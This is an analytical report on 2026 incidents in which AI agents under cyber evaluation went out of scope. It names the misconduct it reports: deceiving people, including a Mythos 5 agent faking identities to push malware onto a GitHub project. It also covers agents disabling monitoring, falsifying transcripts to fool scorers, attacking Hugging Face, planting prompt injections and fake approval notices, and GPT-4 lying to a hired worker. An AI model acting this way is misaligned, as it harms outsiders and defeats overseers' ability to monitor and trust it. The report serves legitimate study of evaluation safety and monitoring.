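*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and AISI partly support this, but other organisations' failures have little bearing on whether OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, OpenAI has to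 isolate its agents from its monitoring systems as carefully as it isolates them from the internet.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It is also asking for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

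80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The penalties would be far larger if a court counted each misled customer separately. Otherwise, a court order about how OpenAI must run its tests would probably cost the company much more than the penalties.

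## Detecting and investigating out-of-scope behaviour

Instructions and isolation won't always keep an agent in scope, so evaluators also need to notice when it goes out of scope and be able to stop it. AISI noticed its agent's out-of-scope behaviour after three days. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face nine days after they first ran commands there, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching records that were up to several months old.

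### Live monitors, network alerts and transcripts

A live monitor can block a command before it takes effect, end the run or alert a person. It has to decide quickly, which is difficult in hacking tests because almost everything the agent does looks like an attack. The monitor has to determine whether the target is a real system. If it checks only one run at a time, it may also miss a plan divided among several agents.

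Network alerts come from the general security software that protects an organisation's computers. This software detects unusual traffic without needing information about the test, so it can catch problems that the evaluators did not think to monitor. But it can easily miss an agent whose traffic looks normal. AISI's alert went off because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

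Reading transcripts after a run can't prevent out-of-scope behaviour during it, but it gives the fullest account of what the agent did, and researchers can search the same transcripts again once they know what to look for. They will still miss anything the transcripts leave out and any runs they didn't think to include.

AISI says a monitor built for its evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Anthropic likewise believes real-time monitoring would have helped reveal its own problem earlier.

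### How long each organisation took

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope activity | 25–28 July | From May; Hugging Face compromised 11–13 July | From April, plus one incident in January |
| First security alert | 28 July, unusual data transfers | 27 June, scanning inside the research network | None |
| How it found the incident | General security monitoring | General security monitoring, then comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Searching old transcripts |
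| When it recognised the incident | 28 July | 20 July | 24 July; August for the January incident |
| Response | Stopped all runs within an hour of the alert | Let the run continue in June; blocked ExploitGym on 20 July | Stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July |
| Public disclosure | 4 August | 21 July | 30 July; 9 September for the January incident |

AISI responded fastest. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real project. AISI then ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

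Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, not because of an alert. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, the two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. The incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer if OpenAI hadn't disclosed the attack, which is a good argument for prompt disclosure.

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could tell from its own evidence who had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to an ExploitGym run. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those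 credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a much earlier chance to act. On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a computer checks others for services it can connect to. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

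Agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before, and they kept using it until it crashed on 4 July. A second alert followed on 5 July, but the leaders who handled it still didn't know about the message board that other staff had identified eight days earlier.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought that a port sweep was normal in a hacking test. A more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped, because the existing one had worked and the staff had correctly identified the source.

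Under OpenAI's new rules, its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

Staff now have to pause a run after an alert unless they can show that the alert was mistaken, whereas previously a run continued unless someone decided it was dangerous. The change will probably help more than the new detectors. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but the June alert came two weeks before the breach and didn't prevent it.

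If false alarms are common, the rule could waste a lot of time, and staff who repeatedly have to pause work for no good reason may apply it less strictly.

### Searching millions of transcripts

AISI's experts could read much of the material from its 122 runs themselves, but OpenAI and Anthropic had far too many runs for that. OpenAI used AI models to search the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past runs.

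Anthropic's first review used AI agents to search about 141,000 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review left out another set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet begun. They found the January incident among the omitted runs. The review had missed these runs because Anthropic was wrong about which tests were connected to the internet, the same kind of mistake that had caused the incidents.

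Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other evaluations and training. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search properly. A method that misses a fifth of all incidents would still find all four 41% of the time, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. One that misses half would find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like. Other incidents may have left different traces, and the first scan would have discarded any that showed no sign of internet access.

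### Would better monitors have stopped the agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested newer or stronger monitors on the transcripts of their own incidents.

OpenAI's coding product has a system called auto-review that checks risky actions. The July evaluation didn't use it, but in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless actions.

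How much protection "most" provides depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose an attack takes ten dangerous actions and the monitor catches each one with a probability of 80%. If the first flag ends the run, the agent's chance of completing the attack is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

If a flag only blocks the action and the agent can try again, each step takes five attempts on average, so the agent can expect to finish all ten steps after about 50 attempts. OpenAI's agents were very persistent and shared what they learned, so blocking individual actions might only have slowed them down. Auto-review normally blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it, but an unattended evaluation has no user to ask.

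Warning an agent isn't a dependable way to stop out-of-scope behaviour. Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and inserted a message telling the model not to touch any system its task didn't name. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its turns came between the message and that action. A monitor that sends one warning and then lets the agent continue may therefore have little lasting effect.

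Anthropic compared several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block actions | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run | Missed Mythos 5, caught the others |

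The last result is the most worrying because it shows that a monitor reading an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistakes. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic is trying to make these monitors harder to mislead.

OpenAI relies heavily on this approach and wants monitors to read the reasoning of every model connected to tools. These monitors would have had an easier job with the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, because those agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer. They might do worse with an agent that has convinced itself its actions are harmless. Evaluators could reduce this weakness by having a second monitor look only at the agent's actions and the systems they affect.

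### How reliable are the transcripts?

Agents sometimes falsify parts of the transcripts that evaluators usually treat as faithful records. Greenblatt and the METR researchers found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but can't rule out that they missed some. The true share is probably above 7%, because their automated search overlooked several known cases of tampering.

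OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, since the transcripts came from OpenAI. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a record after the system stored it. The investigators saw no such changes either, but an unaltered record can still contain false information.

OpenAI also found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive the human evaluators who might read the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators agree. According to Greenblatt, agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and a typical example of the worst cases was a malicious pull request with a misleading description, which would have deceived someone outside the test.

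This is reassuring about the agents' motives, but less so about the reliability of the record, because a false entry written for a program can also mislead a person who reads it later. At least 20% of the agents in the sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

The agents showed no sign of falsifying their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators aren't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so the agents may have had no reason to think anyone would judge it. For now, an agent's reasoning may be a better guide to its plans than the record of its actions, but developers could lose this advantage if they started to reward or punish models for what they write there.

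A model's reasoning can be sincere but wrong, or omit what drove a decision. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

By then Anthropic's researchers had also paused a recorded run and asked the model questions, replayed runs after changing part of the evidence, and used tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity. But the wording of a question can change the answer, and the interpretation tools sometimes produce false explanations. Anthropic still trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them.

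### The METR and Redwood investigation

Outsiders have published an in-depth investigation of only one of the incidents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. The seven questions OpenAI had agreed to covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed.

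OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned changes.

#### Getting a complete set of transcripts

The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing an attack but shows little about how often agents joined one, because it leaves out most of the agents that didn't. The investigators pointed out the gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of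 tokens long.

The investigators also had a copy of the board. They pieced together its 1.2 million relevant entries, mostly fragments of files, into more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators then tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the run that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their sample were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the run, so the investigators could read only a little over 90% of the activity. Anyone investigating a similar incident could copy this simple check.

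The sample included only agents that had found the board, so it reveals very little about the tens of thousands of others that OpenAI had launched.

#### AI agents as investigators

The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. At first the model's cyber classifiers interfered with the investigation, so OpenAI had to switch them off for the investigators too. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, using computing credits worth about $400,000.

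Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors and expect that others remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly identify this as deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

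The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model, so it was reporting on its own copies. The investigators found no specific case of lying but aren't confident they would have noticed one. Using another developer's model for part of the reading would have been a useful check, but it would have meant showing OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's system.

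These problems affect some of the report's conclusions more than others. The investigators could verify simple facts, such as when an agent posted a message. But their general impression of the agents' reasoning depends much more on which examples the AI readers chose and how they summarised them. The investigators suspect this impression may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how well the agents worked together.

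#### How independent was it?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

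METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided the computing credits for free, chose the dates, supplied the evidence and decided whether the investigators could return. The investigators also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

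An investigation on these terms is less independent than one by a regulator that can demand documents. But OpenAI evidently didn't control the findings, because the report contradicts the company's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face and says some transcripts the company supplied contained false information. The restrictions on scope did more to limit what the public could learn, because nobody outside the company examined why its staff had let the run continue in June.

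### METR's reviews of the other incidents

As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published a report on either the AISI or the Anthropic incidents. On 4 August, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out a review and that the two were still discussing its scope.

Anthropic's plans were more advanced. By 9 September it had signed an eight-week agreement that gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The agreement would have ended by early November unless the two sides extended it. METR is due to investigate the January incident along with the other three. This arrangement is much broader than the six days at OpenAI, and it might also show whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which the OpenAI investigation did not cover.

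METR published two other pieces of work on Anthropic in the autumn. They concern different subjects but show how publication rights work in practice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's own account of the danger from misbehaving models, relying only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

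The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much greater access, but much more of its evidence was redacted. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

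This trade-off will be hard to avoid, because outsiders who see more of a company's secrets will base more of their conclusions on information they can't publish.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer-term arrangements for outside assessors to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but can't veto them. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more restricted publication rights.

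OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. A bank can't send its examiners away, and they work for an authority that can punish it, whereas AI companies invited these assessors and negotiated the terms with them. Giving up the veto is still a real concession by Anthropic, because a company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome report without anyone knowing it existed.

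Six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will also depend on AI to read them and on the company to help find the right records. Their main advantage in an incident like OpenAI's would be speed. METR and Redwood's investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. By then OpenAI had shut down the model mainly responsible, so the investigators couldn't question it or rerun any part of the attack with it.

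## The agent that used false identities against an open-source maintainer

In AISI's July incident, one of its agents, running on Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a small open-source project called myNetwork. It proposed the code under one false identity and vouched for it under another. Some of the evidence is public because the agent argued with a stranger on GitHub, whereas the outside investigators of OpenAI's incident could see only what OpenAI gave them. Reuters checked the GitHub exchange against archived messages and emails from the time, in a story that Carrier Management (2026) republished.

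### Seven models on two ranges

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* calls DL-v1 and DL-v2. The agent that attacked myNetwork was working on DL-v2, the new and harder range.

AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, left internet access open and not forbidden deception. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the agent had also received faulty instructions, so it could hardly have succeeded within the rules.

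### How the agent picked its target

After its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed that a computer on the test network was contacting GitHub. It guessed that the computer downloaded software from a project there. If the agent could find that project and change the code, the computer might install the change and let the agent in.

The agent searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. Two coincidences seemed to confirm the guess. The project suited the theme of the exercise, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this proved nothing, because the agent had found the project by searching for that theme. The developer's email address also used a domain that computers on the test network had recently looked up, but the domain belonged to an email provider, so any of the provider's other customers would have matched too.

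According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent mistook two real developers for legitimate targets in this way. Neither had any connection with AISI. The test network didn't depend on their software, so changing the software would have harmed real users without helping the agent reach its flag.

### The argument on GitHub

The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request presented as a bug fix. The code contained a dropper, a small program that installs other malware. The agent looked up the people behind the software and emailed two developers under invented names. Some of the emails led to malicious files. SC Media reports that the agent was trying to infect the developers' computers and steal their GitHub credentials, which would have let it accept its own pull request.

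Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request before anyone had accepted it. He had no connection to the project and was looking for open-source work to put on his résumé after more than 20 internship rejections. He noticed the malware and posted a public warning.

The agent denied that anything was wrong. It removed the malicious code from the pull request, and at one point claimed that the code was left over from private testing and had been included by accident. It kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork and had reviewed the change independently. The Record reports that, according to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, the agent timed its false endorsements to look like independent feedback.

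Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in his own sandbox and asked Claude, which is from the same family of models as the agent he was arguing with, to help him assess it. He concluded that he had been right. The maintainer eventually agreed and closed the pull request for security reasons.

The agent had considered returning under a new identity. According to Willison, the timeline of the run in AISI's technical report covers 34.5 hours. Demir learned that he had been dealing with an AI agent only when AISI contacted him. He had assumed it was a person "because it was clearly lying to me."

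### What a maintainer relies on

When somebody submits a pull request, GitHub shows the maintainer which lines the author wants to add or remove, and other users can comment. If the maintainer merges the pull request, the new lines become part of the official code, and people who install the next version will run them.

Reading the code carefully is the best protection, but it takes time and skill, and a few harmless-looking lines can fetch something dangerous from elsewhere. Maintainers therefore also consider who wrote the change, what other people think of it and how the author responds to questions, all of which the agent faked.

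#### Authorship

A GitHub account usually belongs to someone with a reputation to lose. Other users can look up that person's past work, and a contributor caught planting malware may find it hard to get anything accepted again. These consequences matter little to an agent that can abandon one account and open another. The agent's account also hid that the author was an AI model in the middle of a hacking test. Knowing this would surely have changed how the maintainer read the code.

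#### Independent endorsement

A second opinion is valuable because a second reader may notice what the first one missed. Suppose a maintainer believes that a stranger's pull request has a 10% chance of being malicious. Suppose also that an honest reviewer would approve 90% of safe changes but only 30% of malicious ones. After one honest approval, the chance that the change is malicious is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%.

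An author who controls the reviewing account will approve the change whatever it contains, so the approval should leave the chance that the change is harmful at 10%. A maintainer who takes the approval as honest will underestimate that chance by almost two-thirds. A maintainer who discovers the trick should raise the estimate well above 10%, because people with harmless code rarely need to invent a reviewer.

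The second account also put pressure on Demir. He had been disagreeing with an author who had an obvious interest in the outcome, but now he seemed to be outnumbered by two people who had both looked at the code. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this went beyond autonomous hacking to "interactive deception".

#### An innocent explanation

Honest programmers sometimes leave test code in their work by mistake, so the agent's excuse was plausible. It was also hard to disprove, since reading code doesn't reveal why someone included it. But the excuse conflicted with the agent's claim that the pull request was harmless, and a maintainer who compared the two statements would have had good reason to distrust both.

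Altering the pull request was probably more effective than the excuse. Anyone who later looked only at the latest version would have found no malware and might have concluded that Demir was mistaken. An honest reviewer could have supported the agent by accident. Reviewers who disagree about a change therefore need to check that they are looking at the same version.

#### A human precedent

Piergiorgio Ladisa, who studies the security of software supply chains, told Reuters that hackers had tried at least once before to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. The best-known case involved XZ Utils, a compression program used on many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years and became a maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the original maintainer to share control. In 2024 an engineer discovered that Jia Tan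 had hidden a back door in the program.

The agent's attack was much cruder than the XZ attack. Its identities had no record of useful work, and it tried to win the maintainer's trust within hours. But the XZ attacker had to spend years on one project, while a developer of AI agents can run thousands of copies at once. Ladisa is concerned that agents could greatly increase the number of such attempts.

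### What stopped the attack

AISI says that a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. The Reuters story gives Demir more of the credit, because he raised the alarm and the maintainer later agreed with him. The maintainer might have found the malware anyway. The agent failed to manipulate the maintainer, whose refusal kept the code out of the project.

Demir's sandbox also protected him. According to the timeline Willison describes, a suspicious outsider, presumably Demir, tested some of the agent's malicious code in a sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to it. The malware therefore worked, and if Demir had run it directly on his own computer, the agent might have reached his files and accounts.

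GitHub's defences slowed the agent down. One of the accounts that AISI's agents were using had created several malicious projects. GitHub suspended it, and the agent filed an appeal. GitHub's restrictions also helped AISI discover the incident, because the agent set off the institute's security alert while trying to get around them.

AISI's later experiments suggest that ordinary sign-up checks prevent some attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues placed models in simulated hacking tests and examined why some runs ended without an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 mostly gave up because it met or expected practical obstacles, such as failing to obtain an email address or a GitHub account. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Obstacles protect less reliably than a model's own restraint, since a more capable model may find a way past them.

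The events at myNetwork support AISI's view that some of the attacks nearly succeeded. Demir found the pull request by chance, and the second account made him doubt his correct conclusion. If he had withdrawn his warning, the maintainer would have seen a harmless-looking change with two apparent supporters and no objections.

The damage would probably have been limited in this case, because only a few people had downloaded the maintainer's releases, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. But the agent had picked myNetwork because of a mistaken guess, not because targeting a small project would limit the harm. The guess could just as easily have led it to a program with millions of users.

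AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects outside the test. Demir and the maintainer also spent time defending against an attack by a government institute's test agent, which neither had agreed to do.

### Attacks on AI tools and help for other agents

The developer of myNetwork had another project, myPhotos, and appeared to use Claude Code to work on it. The agent posted what looked like a bug report there, with hidden instructions for the AI assistant. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text. If the model doesn't distinguish them, it may follow instructions in a stranger's bug report as though its user had written them. Demir also found this attack. None of the published accounts mentions an assistant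 following the hidden instructions.

The agent also left a fake automatic notice for the next AI agent that came along, falsely claiming that the pull request had already been approved and only needed merging. An agent that believed this might have merged the request without asking anyone. Maintainers who let AI tools handle incoming requests therefore have to protect the tools from false claims of approval too.

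Some agents also reused the GitHub accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. Neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's two out-of-scope actions involved comparable deception of a person.

### How often did agents go out of scope?

The table breaks down AISI's 19 out-of-scope actions by model. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, which shows roughly how far chance alone could have shifted the rate if every run were independent.

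| Model | Runs | Runs out of scope | Actions | Rate per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine out of 43 runs for the company's model. The overall rate of 8% isn't very useful, because it depends on how many times AISI happened to run each model. It would probably have been higher with twice as many Mythos 5 runs.

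The number of actions is an even worse basis for a rate, because the actions came in clusters. AISI says most of them belonged to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent submitted code, wrote emails and invented a reviewer, all as part of one plan, so its actions aren't separate evidence of how often models make such plans. The attack on myNetwork happened in one of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 2%.

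Counting runs is better, but the runs weren't independent either, because some agents shared accounts. If they had been independent, and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to go out of scope, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But if four of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of scope did so only because the agents had found another agent's materials, the count without those materials would have been 5 runs out of 43, and such a gap would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The figure of four is invented to illustrate how quickly the evidence weakens if runs influence one another.

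The agents also worked under different conditions, because AISI used two ranges of unequal difficulty and some agents had the wrong instructions. If, for example, the Mythos 5 runs were split evenly between the ranges and every out-of-scope run was on the newer, harder one, the rate would be about 42% on that range and zero on the older one. The overall rate of 21% would not be accurate for either range.

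AISI's follow-up experiments show how much the rate depends on the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model was stuck from the start. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less.

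Mythos 5 went out of scope about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and attempted the simulated attack nearly nine times as often. The two ratios may be close partly by luck, because the July ratio rests on a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, and AISI counted any out-of-scope action in July but only attempted deliveries in the simulations. Still, the simulations included 500 runs of each model, which makes it much more likely that Mythos 5 was more prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack outsiders in a hacking test.

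None of these figures can be used to predict how often Mythos 5 would do this for an ordinary customer. AISI says that the models it tested weren't commercially available in that configuration, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### How AISI, the developers and GitHub responded

After the alert, AISI suspended its staff's access to four models, which SC Media lists as Mythos 5, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It contacted Demir, the maintainer and the companies involved. In a statement quoted in Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person.

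GitHub worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. It told Reuters that it had suspended the false accounts under its rules against deception and hacking.

Anthropic's position hardened. On the day of the disclosure, the company said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, after studying the transcripts, Anthropic called the incident "a serious failure of alignment", as Constantin reports. It had judged the three incidents at Irregular much more leniently, as mostly failures in test setup.

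The difference seems justified because AISI, unlike the evaluators at Irregular, hadn't wrongly told its agents that they were offline, and because the Mythos 5 agent kept deceiving people while they openly objected. AISI (2026) likewise treats the incident as partly a failure of alignment.

Anthropic also replayed the incident with newer models, which began the same attack far less often. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Claude models were more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, so some of the improvement may come from that suspicion.

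OpenAI published an account of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions and promised to review its agreements with outside testers.

The attack on myNetwork is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although some commentators suspected that the summer's incidents were staged to show off powerful new models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI sells no models and had to admit several mistakes, and Reuters confirmed the exchange from archived messages and an interview with Demir, who had no part in the test.

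### What maintainers can do

AISI advises organisations to be careful when verifying outside code and contributions, and to get the basics of cyber security right. It recommends treating security as a board responsibility, signing up for a free warning service from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and requiring suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate. This is reasonable advice for a company that uses open-source software, but a volunteer who maintains a small project alone has no board or suppliers. They need to know what to do when two strangers insist that a change is safe and a third says it is malware.

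Demir's response is a good model for that situation. He looked at what the code did, tested it in isolation, and kept his objection even though two accounts disagreed with him. A maintainer who lacks the time or skill to do the same can decline the change. Rejecting a harmless bug fix usually does little damage, because its author can explain it better and resubmit it, while merging malware can harm every user of the program.

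Maintainers can also give almost no weight to endorsements from unknown accounts, however many there are. This would have made the agent's second identity useless without anyone having to prove it was false. Dismissing warnings from unknown accounts in the same way would be a mistake, because the maintainer can check a specific claim about malware in the code, and Demir was himself a stranger to the project.

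AI assistants can help with such checks, as Claude helped Demir. But an assistant that reads bug reports from strangers shouldn't also be able to merge code or run commands outside a sandbox without the maintainer's approval. With that limit, a hidden instruction could still mislead the assistant, but a person would have to approve the action before it did any damage.

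## Other evidence that AI agents deceive people

Before AISI's agent argued with strangers on GitHub, other AI models had lied to a hired worker, written emails that fooled people at universities, and told users that failed jobs had succeeded. What each case reveals depends mostly on whether anyone told or encouraged the model to deceive and whether it was dealing with a real person.

An agent that deceives people when told to has shown only that it can. If it does so without being asked, it also shows a propensity to deceive, which is more worrying in an agent that people leave unsupervised. Simulations are better for measuring how often models deceive, because researchers can repeat a test thousands of times without hurting anyone, but they need real people to find out whether the deception works.

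### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without help. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the worker asked the model whether it was a robot. The model said it wasn't and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer to the puzzle.

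The longer account in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* makes the model look much less independent. The researchers told it to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 and a false name. One researcher carried out the model's browser commands by hand. The worker opened the account, but a CAPTCHA stopped the model when it tried to log in. It planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have seen it either. The researcher replaced this plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

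The model, however, came up with the lie itself. After the worker solved one puzzle, the website presented another, and the worker asked half-jokingly whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one and invent an excuse. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher decided not to trouble the worker again.

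Since the worker had been helpful all along, an honest answer might have worked just as well. One conversation also can't show how often GPT-4 would lie. The false name encouraged the model to pass as a person, although nothing in the published parts of its prompt told it to deny being an AI. OpenAI adds that the versions the team tested were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. Three years later, AISI's agent picked its own target and invented identities, and nobody gave it hints when it got stuck.

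### Phishing experiments on real people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models deceive people when told to. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, divided them at random into four groups, sent them phishing emails and counted how many clicked the link. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails.

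| Author of the email | Personalisation | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
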